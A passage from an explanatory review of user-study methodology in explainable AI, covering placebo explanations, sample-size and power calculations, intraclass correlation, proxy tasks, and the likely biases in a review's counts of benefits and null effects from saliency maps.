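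Müller reports that in a study by Jungmann and colleagues (2023), saliency maps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but maps together with the AI's predictions and confidence scores did. This is why studies need a separate condition that shows only the AI's answer.

### Explanations without information

Comparison with an AI-only group shows how much people gain from an explanation, but not whether the gain comes from its content. People may respond well to an explanation simply because they like having one. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (Mohseni et al., 2018) therefore discusses a proposal to replace the no-explanation baseline with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes some studies that do this, but according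 to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), such studies are still rare.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations. People estimated how large a model's error was, using the model's input, its performance statistics and numerical scores for the influence of each feature. Some also read an explanation that a language model had written for the case, while a placebo group read one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent without text, 47.9 per cent with the right text and 45.8 per cent with the wrong one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. People were significantly more confident with the right text than with no text, but they were nearly as confident with the wrong text, and the difference between the two texts was not significant. Without the placebo group, the researchers might have attributed the increase in confidence to what the explanations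 said.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that the content of explanations affected performance. People who received useful explanations scored higher on puzzles than those who received placebo explanations, although people found the two kinds about equally satisfying.

However, a placebo map should not replace the AI-only group, because it can distract people. In Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, accuracy with Grad-CAM was 1.34 times that of the group without maps, but about 1.41 times that of the placebo group, which saw maps of bottom-up saliency. Comparing Grad-CAM only with the placebo would have overstated its benefit.

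### When a null result is a missed effect

A study with a suitable baseline can still have too few participants. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 126 quantitative user studies and found that 111 (88.1 per cent) reported no power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

Suppose people are right 75 per cent of the time with the AI's answer alone (*p₁*) and 80 per cent with a map as well (*p₂*). Researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gain with the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If all judgments are independent, each condition needs

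$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

judgments. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent chance.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, though, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation *ρ* is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* judgments, the required number grows by the design effect:

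$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 30 judgments per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, so each condition needs about 2,670 judgments, or about 89 people. At a correlation of 0.10, each condition needs about 142 people.

Many of the experiments had about 30 people per group. Under the same assumptions, researchers using groups of 30 would detect the five-point gain only about 37 per cent of the time.

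Showing each person more images reduces the number of people needed only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs at least 55 people per condition, however many images each person judges. Researchers can lower this minimum by having everyone work both with and without maps, because differences between people then largely cancel out. But they must vary the order, or they face the same problem as the studies with repeated readings.

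Ignoring the correlation between a person's answers can also make a chance difference look like a benefit. In the meal experiment, the test of explanations against the AI's answer alone gave *p* = 0.02. The degrees of freedom match 84 people with 24 answers each, so the test evidently treated all 2,016 answers as independent. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the *p*-value would be about 0.13. However, Buçinca and colleagues report repeating the experiment and finding the same main results, which makes a chance finding less likely.

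### A promising result from twelve dermatologists

The sample-size calculation also helps interpret an experiment in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin growths. They worked with a model that first identifies visual concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and bases its diagnosis on them. Everyone could see these concepts and change their values with sliders to see how the diagnosis changed. Half also saw saliency maps.

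The group without maps got 45 of 60 diagnoses right (75.0 per cent), and the group with maps got 49 of 60 right (81.7 per cent). The published *p*-value of 0.09 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether maps help. A two-tailed test would give about 0.18. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 percentage points worse with maps to 17 points better.

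If the true gain were 6.7 points, an experiment with ten images per person would need about 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and this one had six per group. Furby and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to show statistical significance. The result neither establishes a benefit nor counts as evidence that maps don't help.

Even a larger version would not show what a map adds when people otherwise see only the AI's answer, because both groups also had the concept explanations. The paper's second study, in which 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, has the same limitation. Some groups had no explanations, but nobody saw a map without the concepts. Among people who did not use the sliders, those with maps chose the right move less often than those without when the model was highly accurate (83.4 against 86.6 per cent), and more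 often when it was less accurate (83.5 against 75.7 per cent). With about 13 people per group, these differences may well be noise.

### Tasks that make people study the explanation

Predicting the AI's answer is often a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision people would make in practice. The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show how it can mislead. People predicted the AI's decision correctly 64 per cent of the time, whether the explanations were example meals or ingredient lists. When the explanations contained errors, accuracy was again similar for the two kinds, at 40 per cent with example meals and 41 per cent with ingredient lists.

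The two explanations did equally well on the proxy task, which did not show the advantage that the example meals had in the real decisions when the AI was wrong. But the two experiments also gave people different information. Those doing the proxy task knew the true fat content, and those making the real decisions saw the AI's recommendation.

The way researchers observe people may also change the results. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more participants to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the example meals, as most people had in the proxy task. But most of those who made the same decisions silently had preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations, though 11 people, most of them graduate students, are too few to be sure.

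Experiments with saliency maps could have the same problem, so benefits in AI-focused tasks may not carry over to decisions made with an AI's help. But for a developer checking whether a model is sound, judging the model is the real task.

### Which way the counts are biased

These weaknesses affect Müller's counts of benefits, null effects and costs in different ways. The table gives the most likely direction for each.

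| Feature of the studies or the review | Likely effect on the counts |
|---|---|
| Comparison with chance or random pixels | More benefits |
| Comparison with unaided work only | More benefits if the AI is good, more costs if it is poor |
| Small groups | More null effects |
| No statistical test, or answers treated as independent | More benefits and costs |
| Several outcomes per study | More of all three |
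| Selective reporting | More benefits, especially for new methods |
| Exclusion of simulated maps | Fewer benefits and costs |
| Crowdworkers and everyday photographs | More null effects |
| Coding of tasks by one person | Little change in the totals, but less reliable differences between tasks |

About 32 of the 68 studies in the review reported no statistical analysis of performance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, advises researchers to report how many people were in each group, exactly what each group saw and which statistical test they used. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a null result means there was no effect or the study missed it, or whether a reported benefit is due to chance.

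Selective reporting is harder to measure. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of the papers it examined (0.70 per cent) tested their claims with people. It also found evaluations in which people compared the new explanation with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. After a disappointing result, researchers can also leave out the user study or report only the comparisons that worked, which probably inflates the benefits of new methods. In Haag's meta-analysis, the studies with the highest risk of bias also had the largest gains.

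Excluding simulated maps probably removed strong results in both directions, such as those from the chocolate experiments. The lung cancer and pneumothorax studies would also be unlikely to qualify for the review, because Müller excluded target detection studies that had no AI-only condition. This rule prevents spurious benefits, but Müller did not apply it to studies that compared maps with chance.

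Inattentive crowdworkers make effects harder to detect. If a fifth of them answer yes-or-no questions at random, a true gain from 75 to 80 per cent shrinks to a gain from 70 to 74 per cent, and detecting it takes about 1,970 independent judgments instead of about 1,090. Screening can prevent much of this, and Colin and colleagues excluded more than a third of their participants. Lu and colleagues found large differences in ability between workers, but these hardly affected the ranking of the attribution methods.

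How tasks were coded matters most for the contrast between AI-focused and image-focused studies. Müller, the review's only author, mentions no second coder and sometimes put very similar tasks into different categories, such as tasks where people accept or reject an AI's label.

A few such decisions could change the result. If a second coder moved three of the AI-focused studies with benefits to the image-focused category, the share with a benefit would fall from 63 to 59 per cent (16 of 27) for AI-focused tasks and rise from 33 to 44 per cent (8 of 18) for image-focused ones, halving the gap. Müller has published the full table of 70 variables per study, so other researchers could recode the tasks without looking at the outcomes and check how often they agree.
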